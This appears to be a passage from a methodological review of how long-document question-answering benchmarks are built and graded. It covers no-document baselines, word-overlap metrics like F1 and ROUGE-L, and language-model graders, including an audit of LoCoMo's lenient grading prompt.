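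### No-document baselines for current tests

In *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) gave five models the test's 503 questions with and without the documents. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the strongest of the five. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Type of question | Number | With documents | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 175 | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| Several documents | 125 | 44.0% | 25.6% |
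| Learning a task from a long text | 81 | 58.0% | 32.1% |
| Long conversations | 39 | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| Code repositories | 50 | 56.0% | 34.0% |
| Tables and other structured data | 33 | 51.5% | 18.2% |
| All | 503 | 50.1% | 33.1% |

The other four models scored between 25.8% and 30.0% overall without the documents, which is close to guessing. But on questions about one document, the largest group, GPT-4o gained only 8.6 points from having the document, and the small model GLM-4-9B scored 30.9% with or without it.

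Bai and colleagues suggest that models had seen some of the documents, novels and code repositories in training. That is plausible, but the scores would look the same if the answer options or general knowledge gave some answers away. GPT-4o is less likely to have memorised the conversations, for example, yet it answered 15 of the 39 questions about them correctly (38.5%). Guessing would get about 10, so the difference may just be luck. Replacing the names in the documents and questions would help separate memory from the other explanations.

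All five models date from 2024. Newer models have probably memorised more, so GPT-4o's 33.1% is not a reliable baseline for a model released in 2026.

Tests without answer options have lower baselines. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, which has 2,250 questions about 800 PDF files. Six leading models answered from the question alone and got between 9.1% and 15.2% right, with an average of 11.2% and GPT-5 scoring highest. The researchers attribute about 3 points of the average to lucky guesses on yes-or-no and either-or questions, and about 8 to facts the models had memorized from public documents.

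*From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes a question-answering system that the researchers also ran with its documents removed. When told to use only the (now empty) context, the system got nothing right on any of their tests. When told to answer from its own knowledge, it recovered most of its usual score on KILT, a collection of tasks based on Wikipedia, but still scored near zero on LOONG, which asks about sets of financial reports, legal cases and research papers. A no-document baseline therefore means little unless the model has been encouraged to guess.

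Some test makers use the baseline to find and remove questions that models can answer without the document. For *RECON* (2026), a test of how well AI agents combine facts from long case files, three models attempted all 1,604 questions without the files. The makers removed the 190 questions that at least two models got right. The models were told to abstain when unsure, so the filter may have missed questions that they would usually have guessed correctly.

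Accuracy without the passage can be substantial even after filtering. Eltahir and colleagues removed every QuALITY question that two of three models could answer without the passage. Other models still kept, on average, 44% of their multiple-choice accuracy when the passage was missing. At that rate, a model that scores 80% with the passage would score about 35% without it, ten points more than guessing.

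### What a 25-point gap measures

Suppose that a model scores 35% on a test without the document and 60% with it. The gap of 25 points measures how much the document raised the share of answers marked correct. It is tempting to conclude that the model answered 25% of the questions by understanding the document, but the two scores don't support this. The results for 100 questions might look like this:

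| | Right with the document | Wrong with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong without it | 30 | 35 |

The model gained 30 questions and lost 5, perhaps because a distractor misled it on those 5, so the gap is 25 questions. Other combinations, such as 25 gained and none lost, give the same gap.

For the 30 questions it got right both times, the model may have read the relevant pages or relied on memory when it had the document. The gap also doesn't show how the model got the 30 new answers. It may have connected the right passages or copied a figure from the sentence that best matched the question. The two scores are consistent with the model having answered anywhere from 0 to 60 questions from the evidence.

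Guessing distorts the gap too. If the test has four options, and the model either knows an answer or picks at random, its score s comes from knowing a share k of the answers, where

s = k + (1 − k)/4

For s = 35% this gives k = 13%, and for s = 60% it gives k = 47%. The share of answers the model knows has risen by 33 points, more than the 25-point raw gap, because some of the answers it now knows were lucky guesses before. By the same formula, GPT-4o's 17-point gap on LongBench v2 becomes about 23 points.

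Whether 25 points is a lot also depends on how much the model could have gained. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, proposes a third score for this, which the model gets when it sees only the passages that contain the evidence. The share of the possible gain that the model achieves with the whole document is then

(score with document − score without) / (score with evidence only − score without)

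If our model scores 65% with the evidence alone, it achieves 25 of a possible 30 points, or 83%. If it scores 95% with the evidence alone, it achieves 25 of 60, or 42%, and the long document is lowering its score considerably. Xia warns that the third score is not a strict upper limit, because whoever marked the evidence may have left out helpful sentences nearby, so the share can exceed 100%. The share also doesn't show how the model used the evidence.

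*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* claims more than its baseline supports. It argues that when a model scores above 80% with the documents, the 70 or more points above the baseline represent "genuine comprehension". The low baseline rules out memory as the main explanation, but not word matching. In the same paper, a plain search for three-word sequences from the question returned about one page per question and recovered 51% of the evidence pages. For many MADQA questions, then, matching words is enough to find the right page, and the model may only have to copy the answer from it.

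### Hard to find, or a lot to find

These shortcuts suggest that a document's length is a poor guide to how much of it a question requires. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, describe tasks by two other properties. Scope is the minimum amount of information needed, and dispersion is how hard that information is to find. Dispersion is higher when the information is obscurely worded, scattered among irrelevant text, or given in fewer places.

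They illustrate this with the Wikipedia article on New York City. A question about the city's population is low in both scope and dispersion, because the answer is one number in an obvious place. Counting the syllables in the article has the largest possible scope but low dispersion, since every word is needed and none is hard to find. Asking whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy hit the city raises dispersion, because the answer requires at least two separate passages. Asking what makes the city prominent in the world is high in both scope and dispersion.

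The tunnel question has a small scope because two short passages are enough to answer it. Its dispersion is high because the note on page 263 is obscurely worded and appears only once. NoLiMa also makes one sentence harder to find without requiring the model to use more of the text. The shortcuts reduce scope below what the question's author intended, so that a model can answer a HotpotQA question from one paragraph instead of two, and a question about a memorized document without using the text.

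Goldman and colleagues placed existing tests on the two scales and found few that were high on both. They offer no way to measure either property and say that the placement involved considerable subjective judgement. Still, later results support the idea that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) made artificial tasks of 128,000 tokens harder in several ways without changing their length. Leading models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on many of the easy versions and much worse on the hard ones.

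### Keeping to short contexts

If a question's scope is small, a model shouldn't need the whole document in its context window at once. Belcak and colleagues checked this on three long-document tests. They stored the documents as text files and gave the model tools to search for words and to read up to 8,000 characters at a time. They limited the context to 16,000 tokens. When it reached 12,000, the model wrote notes on what it had found and continued in a new context containing only the question and the notes.

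| Test | Opus 4.5, baseline | Opus 4.5, short contexts | GPT 5.6 Sol, baseline | GPT 5.6 Sol, short contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| LOONG (average score) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |

Short contexts lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on LongBench v2 by 0.4 points and raised every other score. The baseline runs were meant to give the models the full documents. The token counts support this for LOONG and AA-LCR, where the input was about 170,000 and 100,000 tokens per question. On LongBench v2, however, the baseline used only about 35,000 new tokens per question for Opus and 18,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol, although the documents average 104,000 words. Those runs probably didn't include the full text of many documents, so the LongBench v2 row may compare two kinds of partial reading.

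The gains on the other two tests may not come from short contexts themselves. On LOONG, Opus wrote about 190 tokens per question when it had the full documents and about 4,200 when it searched them, so it had far more opportunity to reason and check its answer when searching. A fairer comparison would let the model write the same amount in both conditions.

Belcak and colleagues conclude that these tests require little information, however long the documents are, and some of the recorded runs support this. To answer a LOONG question about which of three papers cite each other, the model searched two of them for the name of the third. In the typical AA-LCR run, the model never needed to write notes, so everything it read fitted into one short context.

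On the other reading, searching a document and taking notes is a way of comprehending it. People rarely hold 300 pages in mind, and someone who uses the index, reads a few pages closely and writes down what matters may understand a report well. In one LongBench v2 run, the model had to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a grammar about a million characters long. It searched for a word from the sentence, read the 36 lines around the match and then looked up more of the grammar. The model found the passage by matching a word, but it also had to apply the grammar explained there to translate the sentence.

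The two readings are compatible, because a question can require little text at once and still require the model to understand that text. Under the definition of comprehension used here, a correct answer has to depend on the relevant parts of the document, but those parts don't have to be in the context window together. The LOONG and AA-LCR results do show that a high score isn't evidence that a model can take in 100,000 tokens at once, because the same models score at least as well without doing so.

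Selective reading also has a weakness that these averages don't show. An agent searching the transport report could stop at page 41, as could any selection step that relies on the question's words. To reach page 263, the agent would have to try words like "settlement" or "withdrawn". Questions that depend on the whole text would be even harder for this method.

### Finding the context without following it

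Even when a model has the relevant passage and can identify it, the passage may not affect the answer. He, Villavicencio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MWE-ECL* with familiar expressions that have both a literal and a figurative meaning. One text begins by describing a warehouse that stores sacks of beans. The sentence "During the closing shift, Riley spilled the beans" appears after up to about 128,000 tokens of neutral filler, and the model has to choose whether Riley revealed a secret or actual beans fell. In a matching text, the opening describes a team guarding confidential plans, which makes the figurative reading correct.

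The researchers asked each model three things in separate prompts: which reading is right, what scene the text opened with, and which reading it would choose without that scene. The third prompt works like a no-document baseline for each item, showing which reading the model prefers by default. The researchers could then identify cases where the opening scene should change the answer.

DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the scene in 98.9% of these cases but chose the matching reading in 80.6%. In the other 34 of the 175 cases, it kept its default reading. Of the seven other models, three chose correctly every time and four did so in 87.0% to 93.5% of cases. In all 19 errors on the expression "cold feet", the model identified a scene about literally cold feet and still chose the figurative meaning.

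Asking about the scene separately might have reminded the model of something it had overlooked when choosing a reading. He and colleagues therefore put both questions into one prompt for three of the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro then identified every scene but chose the right reading in only 90% to 92% of cases. The gap between identifying the scene and choosing the right reading was 4 to 6 points for MiniMax-M3 and zero for GLM-5.1.

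A strong association between the words and their usual meaning appears to matter more than the length of the text, and it can override the document much as a remembered fact can. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the right reading in 89.1% of cases across all seven distances and in 88.0% at the longest one. The test covers only 25 English expressions, most of them chosen because their figurative meaning is so familiar, so it exaggerates how often this mistake would happen with an ordinary report.

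The models also had to reply with a single letter, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning for five of the eight. The three models that made no errors, Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1, were the three that kept their provider's default settings. Reasoning before answering may therefore close the gap, but He and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

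## Grading by word overlap with a reference answer

The grading methods that need the least computation compare the words in the model's answer with those in the reference answer, without using a language model. Researchers first used them on tests with short passages, like SQuAD, and later on questions about whole books.

### Four ways to compare two strings

Most string graders begin by normalising both texts. The usual SQuAD procedure puts everything in lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. Exact match then gives 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise.

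Token F1 gives partial credit. Its "tokens" are whole words, not the pieces of text that a model reads. If the answer has |a| words, the reference has |r| words and they share c words, precision P is c/|a|, recall R is c/|r|, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2c / (|a| + |r|)

If a question has several accepted answers, the grader compares the model's answer with each and keeps the highest score, as in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026).

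F1 ignores word order, so "Harwick sued Dunmore" gets full marks against "Dunmore sued Harwick". ROUGE-L takes order into account by replacing c with ℓ, the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

ROUGE-L = 2ℓ / (|a| + |r|)

Here ℓ is 1 for the two lawsuits, so the score is only 0.33.

The containment rule, often called substring exact match, accepts any answer that contains the reference string. NoLiMa, for example, checks whether the answer contains the right name.

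Scores with the same name can follow different rules. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), exact match compares the sets of words in the two texts and ignores their order, so it would treat the two lawsuits as identical. The same paper warns that deleting punctuation can change decimals and negative numbers. On the tunnel item, this would turn "£4.38 million" into "£438 million", which matches the reference exactly.

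### A wrong answer that outscores a correct one

Suppose a question about a company's annual report has the reference answer "The board rejected the merger in March". Removing the articles leaves five words: board, rejected, merger, in, March.

One model answers, "The board approved the merger in March." This also has five words after normalisation and shares four of them with the reference, so precision and recall are both 4/5 and F1 is 0.80. Another model answers, "Directors voted against combining the two companies that March." This has eight words after normalisation, and only "March" is in the reference, so F1 is 2/(8 + 5), or 0.15. The answer that reverses the board's decision scores about five times as high as the correct one.

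The table adds two more answers. The ROUGE-L column keeps the articles, as common software for it does.

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board approved the merger in March | No | 0 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Directors voted against combining the two companies that March | Yes | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| In March the board rejected the merger | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 |
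| It is not true that the board rejected the merger in March | No | 0 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 1 |

No pass mark for F1 can separate the correct answers from the wrong ones, because any mark low enough to accept the second answer also accepts the first and the fourth. F1 counts every word equally, so "rejected", which determines whether the answer is correct, counts no more than "in". An answer that changes one word in a reference of n different words scores (n − 1)/n, or 0.90 for ten words, so the same mistake lowers the score less as references get longer.

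### Why long documents make this worse

Questions about long documents often call for an explanation, and models tend to reply in full sentences even when no explanation is needed. An answer that contains all of a four-word reference plus 16 other words has an F1 of 0.33.

*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) measured how wordiness affects F1 scores on LoCoMo, a test about long conversations. If the reference is "Sweden", the answer "The country is Sweden" gets an F1 of 0.40 (or 0.50 if the grader deletes "the"). The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the full conversations with three answering prompts, and its average F1 was 18.7%, 36.1% or 52.9% depending on the prompt. The prompt that asked for terse answers produced the highest score. They attribute the whole 34-point range to wordiness, and this range is larger than many of the reported differences between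 models on such tests.

Even a simple fact can be worded in many ways. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) describes a LoCoMo question that asks how many doctor's appointments there were in March. The reference answer is "2". A model correctly answered "Two doctors" and named both, but its F1 score was close to zero.

Wrong answers from a long document, however, can share much of the reference's wording, because a model misled by a similar passage often repeats its names and terms. Suppose the tunnel item's reference were a full sentence, "The final cost of the Harwick tunnel was £438 million". The outdated sentence on page 41, "The total cost of the Harwick tunnel was £412 million", would have an F1 of 0.75. A correct answer based on page 263, "Spending on the crossing came to £438m after the settlement", would score zero. The shared wording that leads the model to page 41 therefore also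 raises the grade of its wrong answer.

### What the containment rule lets through

Under the containment rule, extra words don't lower the score, even when they are wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Ho, Boudin and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. The question asked which profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, and the reference was "actor". A model answered, "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer." The human grader marked this wrong, but the containment rule would accept it because it contains "actor". F1's penalty for long answers is useful here, since it would lower the score to 0.22.

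An answer can also mention the reference only to reject it. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which passes when the reference is Edward Hopper. To catch such cases, the researchers had a language model read one model's long answers in full and searched the other models' answers for negations. Their rule also accepts an answer that is part of the reference, so "March" would pass as an answer to the merger question.

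Very short reference answers can match by accident. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests how well models extract values from technical datasheets, the reference "1" matches the first digit of "1.7". When the researchers deliberately compared references with text extracted for other items, 13 of 600 pairs passed for one model and 17 of 600 for another. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) prevents some accidental matches by requiring the reference to appear as a complete word or phrase.

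Containment can also reject correct answers. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) lists cases where the answer used a different date format, a different Cyrillic spelling of a name, or a different grammatical ending on a country's name. *ConvMem* (2026) says its containment score accepts "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne", but neither string contains the other, so strict containment would reject it.

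For short factual answers, the rule may still do more good than harm. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) examined a small sample of 15 answers that containment accepted and exact match rejected. An audit by AI models confirmed ten as correct and left five unresolved.

### How often string scores agree with people

Ho and colleagues compared string-matching scores with human judgments on four sets of questions about short texts, including HotpotQA. They sampled 200 questions and discarded 39 because their reference answers were wrong. Eight open models had answered the remaining 161 questions, and a person marked each of the 1,288 answers correct or incorrect.

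For each model, the researchers calculated the correlation between the human verdicts and each automatic score, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 with a pass mark of 0.5, and 0.85 for the grading model Qwen 2.5 72B. The researchers had removed the wrong references, so an answer that matched exactly was almost certainly correct. Exact match must therefore have correlated poorly mostly because it rejected correct answers, such as "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)" when the reference was "EPA".

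The HotpotQA results show that some models lose more marks in this way than others, which can make comparisons between them unfair. In the last column, exact matches count as correct and Qwen 2.5 72B grades the rest.

| Model | Exact match | Token F1 | With grading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 7.1 | 26.1 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 68.2 | 85.9 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 41.2 | 56.9 | 82.4 |
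| Qwen 2 72B | 38.4 | 55.0 | 91.5 |

Mixtral is 45 points behind Llama 3.1 8B by exact match, but the gap is 1.3 points with the grading model. The larger Qwen 2 model is slightly below the smaller one on both string scores but 9 points above it with the grading model. The grading model also makes errors, but its grades matched people's far more often than the string scores did, so most of Mixtral's exact-match deficit probably reflects how it phrases its answers.

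Agreement with human scores varies greatly with the type of question. *KoBLEX* (2025) found correlations of 0.61 for F1 and 0.32 for ROUGE-L on legal questions. In *CUS-QA* (2025), which asks about local knowledge, ROUGE-L and two similar scores had correlations above 0.85, probably because many answers are names. But *CUS-QA* compared the average scores of whole systems, so errors on individual answers could cancel out, whereas Ho and colleagues compared verdicts one answer at a time.

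In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of paragraph-length answers. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.11 with those ratings. Checking each answer for the required short facts gave 0.41, about the same as the 0.42 from GPT-4o as a grader, although a more detailed grading prompt reached 0.55. ROUGE-L did better on factual questions with closed answers, where its correlation of 0.56 was slightly higher than the grading model's. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, its correlation ranged from −0.14 to 0.29, depending on which model had written the answers. String matching can therefore work for long answers if it checks for specific facts or if the question has a closed answer.

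### Questions about whole books

Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) built *HELMET*, a collection of long-document tests, and chose a grader for each. For NarrativeQA, the older test on novels and film scripts, they replaced word overlap with GPT-4o, which compares the answer with the reference answers and rates its correctness from 0 to 3. In their preliminary experiments, correct answers often shared few words with the references. They attributed this to the references' length, since a long answer can be worded in more ways than a name.

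Yen and colleagues kept ROUGE for another set of questions about novels, where most answers are names, and containment for needle tests and questions about retrieved passages. Under F1, a Claude model that added chatty text to its answers scored below the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, and the grading model reversed that order. They count this in the grading model's favour because they expect the larger model to do better. That expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the grades match human verdicts, and the agreement figures they report are for summaries.

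For summaries of novels at the longest input length, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B had similar ROUGE-L scores (17.0 and 16.4), but the grading model gave them 32.9 and 3.1. A summary that repeated one sentence about the study of grammar hundreds of times would still score 12.3 on ROUGE-L.

For *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) took the books in NarrativeQA's test set, removed plays and mismatched texts, and used a language model to correct faulty questions and reference answers. These corrections changed 38% of the items. Two of the researchers then rated seven models' answers from 1 to 5, using 500 questions from the original test and 500 from the corrected one.

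The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the seven models matched the human ranking, measured by Kendall's τ. A τ of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and about 0 means the score ordered half of the pairs of models as people did.

| Score | NarrativeQA | LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Token F1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| METEOR | 0.15 | 0.44 |
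| GPT-4.1, references only | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, references and plot summary | 0.51 | 0.56 |

METEOR is another word-overlap score, but it also matches synonyms and different forms of a word. On the corrected questions, it did at least as well as GPT-4.1 without the summary.

These figures are very uncertain because they are based on only seven models. On LiteraryQA, the 95% interval is −0.24 to 0.39 for F1 and −0.14 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1 without the summary. The data don't show that a grading model with only the references ranks models better than F1 does. The evidence is stronger for METEOR on the corrected questions and for GPT-4.1 with the summary, because their intervals exclude zero.

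On the full LiteraryQA test, the open model NExtLong-8B had the highest F1, 0.41, while Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.28. When Prometheus 2, a small grading model, rated a sample of the answers, Claude ranked first and NExtLong last. NExtLong's answers matched a reference exactly 20% of the time and Claude's 4%, so NExtLong probably scored higher on F1 because its answers were short and in the references' style. The references in NarrativeQA average only about four words, which suggests that the length of the models' answers matters at least as much as reference length, which Yen and colleagues blamed.

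### Where string scores are still useful

String scores take very little computation, and the same answers always get the same score. Grading models can be less consistent. In *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), a model graded the same 50 outputs 20 times, and the share it marked correct ranged from 0.30 to 0.38. The paper's results use only string scores. For questions that require a list, its main score counts an answer as correct only if it contains every item, because F1 would give partial lists credit.

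Word-overlap scores are also accurate when the answer is a single name, number or option letter. On *ListQA* (2026), where answers are lists of short facts, a ROUGE score with a pass mark agreed with people nearly as well as a grading model did (0.74 versus 0.79, corrected for chance agreement).

In 2026, researchers often choose the grader according to the type of answer. *SAGE* (2026), which tests a way of selecting text from long documents, uses exact match for QuALITY's multiple-choice questions and a grading model for open answers. Some researchers report both a word-overlap score and a grading model's score as a check. Banerjee and colleagues graded answers about long documents by F1 and by GPT-5, and both methods ranked the test conditions in the same order. However, the gap between giving a model the whole document and giving it selected passages was larger under GPT-5, because F1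 penalised Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for adding explanations to yes-or-no answers. *Not One Belief* kept containment as its main score because the grading model missed an accuracy standard the researchers had set in advance.

Ho and colleagues accept every exact match and send only the remaining answers to a grading model. This gives nearly the same scores as having the model grade every answer.

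## Grading by a language model that sees the reference answer

Unlike a word-overlap score, a grading model can recognise that "directors voted against combining the two companies" means the same as "the board rejected the merger". Its grades depend on its instructions as well as its ability, and some widely copied instructions tell it to accept answers that never state the fact in question.

### What the grading model receives

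For each item, the testing program inserts the question, the reference answer and the model's answer into a fixed grading prompt, sends it to the grading model and reads a verdict from the reply. *LazyMem* (2026), which tests long-term memory for AI agents, uses a typical setup. DeepSeek-V4-Pro receives those three texts, with no indication of which system wrote the answer, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. Its temperature is set to zero, so it picks the most likely next token each time, which makes its verdicts more consistent.

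The prompt usually leaves out the document, which saves a lot of computation. With 500 questions about texts of 100,000 tokens, the grading model would otherwise have to process 50 million tokens for every system tested. On the tunnel item, the grading model can match "£438m" to the reference and reject "£412 million" without being given page 263. But it can't check whether the reference is right, or whether extra details in the answer are true.

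An example in *Synthius-Mem* (2026) shows that a reference answer may not give a grading model enough information to judge a response, although the paper uses it to argue against word-overlap scores. The question is what setback Melanie faced in October 2023, and the reference answer is that she got hurt and had to take a break from pottery. A memory system, answering as Melanie, described a serious car accident on a family trip to the Grand Canyon. The paper counts this as correct because it takes both answers to describe the same injury. But the system's answer doesn't mention an injury or pottery, and the reference doesn't mention a car. A grading model given only these sentences can't determine whether they describe the same event.

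Errors can also arise when a program reads the grading model's verdict. The prompt in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) first asks for a one-sentence explanation followed by CORRECT or WRONG, then asks for only a label in JSON, a machine-readable format. The program accepts a JSON label with an explanation around it but rejects the bare word CORRECT. In the stored results, a zero can mean a wrong answer, a badly formatted reply or a failed request. The researchers no longer have the raw replies, so they can't count the formatting failures. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) records invalid labels and failed requests as unresolved, which keeps them separate from wrong answers.

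### A prompt that asks for generosity

LoCoMo is a test with questions about conversations that two people hold over many sessions. Its makers scored answers by F1, but according to *Synthius-Mem*, every memory system published in the last two years has been graded by a language model instead. Researchers often leave out LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which ask about things the conversation doesn't contain. *Memori* (2026) leaves them out to keep its results comparable with earlier ones, and uses the remaining 1,540 questions.

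Several LoCoMo grading prompts derive from one in the appendix of *Mem0* (2025), which describes a memory system of that name. According to the prompt, each question is about something one speaker should know about the other. Its example question is what the speaker got on a trip to Hawaii, and the reference answer is "A shell necklace". Under the prompt's instructions, the answer may be much longer than the reference, but the grading model should be "generous" and accept it "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer".

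The warning about length avoids F1's penalty for full sentences, but the same-topic rule allows much more. A grading model that took the rule literally would accept "You brought back a souvenir" on the shell necklace item, and arguably "You got a T-shirt" too. On the tunnel item, it would accept "The cost changed after a settlement with the builder", which gives no cost, and "£412 million", which is wrong.

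The rule for dates is stricter, since the answer has to refer to the same date or period as the reference. But the prompt also includes an instruction to be generous with relative expressions such as "last Tuesday". Without the conversation, the grading model has no date for the speaker's remark, so it can't work out which Tuesday they meant.

*Cognis* (2026) adapts this prompt and calls the approach generous, and *ERSkill* (2026) repeats the same-topic rule. Other researchers have written stricter prompts. For LoCoMo, *LiCoMemory* (2025) requires an answer to contain the correct answer, be equivalent to it or include all the steps needed to reach it. It has a separate prompt for facts that changed during a conversation. This prompt accepts an answer that also mentions outdated information, as long as the updated answer is the required one. Under that rule, "£412 million at first, later revised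 to £438 million" would correctly pass.

*Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* (2026) uses a grading model to score LoCoMo answers from 0 to 3. An answer that contradicts the reference gets 0, and one that is vague or generic gets 1. Mem0's prompt has no category for vague answers, so the grading model has to mark them correct or wrong.

### The LoCoMo audit

In *We audited LoCoMo*, Penfield Labs (2026) tested how a LoCoMo grader handles answers that are wrong but on topic. The auditors generated such answers for all 1,540 questions and had GPT-4o mini grade them, using the settings and prompts of published evaluations. The grader rejected about 89% of the answers that contained a specific error, such as a wrong name or date. It accepted 62.81% of the vague answers, which identified the right topic but gave no specific details.

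The necklace question shows why vague answers are harder to catch than wrong ones. If the answer is "a surfboard", the grader can detect that it conflicts with the reference, "a shell necklace". "A souvenir you liked" doesn't conflict with the reference and may even be true, but it doesn't tell the user what the souvenir was.

The grading errors may come as much from the prompt as from the model. If the prompt contained the same-topic rule, GPT-4o mini was following its instructions when it accepted vague answers. Grading the same answers with a stricter prompt would show how much of the 62.81% comes from the prompt's wording.

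The auditors also checked the reference answers and found 99 errors that affect scores, or 6.4% of the questions. One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation contains only the words "this beauty" and a picture caption about a red sports car. The name comes from a search term for a stock photo, and no memory system is given that term. In another case, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the reference answer gives a Sunday. A further 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

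Penfield concludes that a perfect system could score at most about 93.6%, or 1,441 out of 1,540. This assumes that the grader rejects every correct answer that disagrees with a faulty reference, but a lenient grader might well accept "a red sports car" for the Ferrari. A system can also gain marks by making the same mistake as the reference, such as confusing the same two speakers. Reported scores can therefore exceed 93.6%, which is the most a system can earn from correct answers that match correct references. *Synthius-Mem* reports 94.4% on LoCoMo, though it used GPT-4.1 mini as its grader and the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

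The auditors have an interest in the result. Penfield develops long-term memory for AI assistants, which competes with systems that report LoCoMo scores, and it has disclosed its work on a memory project. Penfield's *Proposal* also outlines a new test whose grader would have to reject more than 95% of deliberately wrong answers. However, the auditors published their scripts and the full list of reference errors, so others can check the work.

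GPT-4o mini is a small model from July 2024, and a newer one might grade better. But researchers still use it, perhaps to keep their results comparable with earlier scores. In November 2026, *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* used GPT-6 Luna to answer all 1,540 questions and GPT-4o mini to grade the answers.

The audit also doesn't measure how often real systems give vague answers, because its test answers were deliberately wrong. Penfield argues that a weak memory system typically finds the right conversation but extracts nothing specific from it. That is plausible, but the audit can't confirm it.

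### Answers that models actually gave

Graders have done much better in studies of ordinary answers. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested models on South Korean fire-safety law, using 876 questions from a government petition portal and the National Fire Agency's official replies as reference answers. They instructed GPT-4o, the grader, to accept only answers that were factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive compared with the official reply.

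To check the grader, two of the researchers marked answers that GPT-4o had written. The table shows shares of all the answers they checked.

| | People: correct | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers, and 28.0% of all answers were wrong, so its false-accept rate (the share of wrong answers it marked correct) was 0.9/28.0, or about 3%. Its false-reject rate (the share of correct answers it marked wrong) was 10.8/72.0, or 15%. GPT-4o was considerably stricter than the researchers, even though it was grading its own answers.

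One wrongly rejected answer was about whether fire detectors can be left out of any part of a vehicle ramp that is open to the outside air. The official reply was that the ramp may fall under an exemption for places where air flows in from outside, and that the local fire station should be consulted on the details. The model listed all the exemptions in the relevant standard, including that one. The people accepted the list, but the grader did not. Its verdict is defensible, since the list doesn't identify which exemption applies to the ramp. The people could also confirm the extra details in the legal documents, whereas the grader had only the official reply.

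Chae and colleagues' example of a wrongly accepted answer resembles the vague answers in the LoCoMo audit. The question was when a military unit should carry out its first fire inspection if nobody knows when its building was approved for use. The official reply was to ask the Ministry of National Defense for the date, but the model suggested checking the regulations or asking the fire authorities. Chae and colleagues explain the error in two incompatible ways. They write in their main discussion that the grader accepted a generic answer that lacked the necessary name. In their notes on the example, they write that the answer was sound and the grader gave too much weight to the missing name, which would be a reason to reject the answer. Only the first explanation fits, because the grader accepted the answer and people rejected it.

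In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) found even fewer errors on HotpotQA. Three commercial models answered 50 questions, given various combinations of five source paragraphs. A program first accepted answers that matched the reference almost exactly. GPT-5 mini then judged whether each remaining answer was equivalent to the reference.

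An expert reviewed 100 randomly chosen judgments. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was 98.89%, and the grader accepted every correct answer. The false-accept rate, the share of wrong answers that were accepted, was 0.90%. These figures fit 1,000 answers, of which 445 were correct and 555 wrong, with 5 of the wrong ones accepted. They can't describe 100 single answers, because that precision would mean one error among 90 accepted answers, and one error among the 11 wrong answers would be a false-accept rate of 9%. Since GPT-5 mini graded up to ten attempts at a question at once, each of the 100 judgments probably covered ten answers.

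If so, the sample contained plenty of wrong answers, but many were probably easy to reject. The researchers often withheld a paragraph needed for the answer and instructed the models to reply "N/A" when the sources didn't contain it, and a grader can hardly mistake "N/A" for a name or a date. A length limit also cut off some responses before the model had settled on an answer. The grader rarely misjudged these truncated responses, and those it wrongly accepted typically mentioned the correct answer as a candidate.

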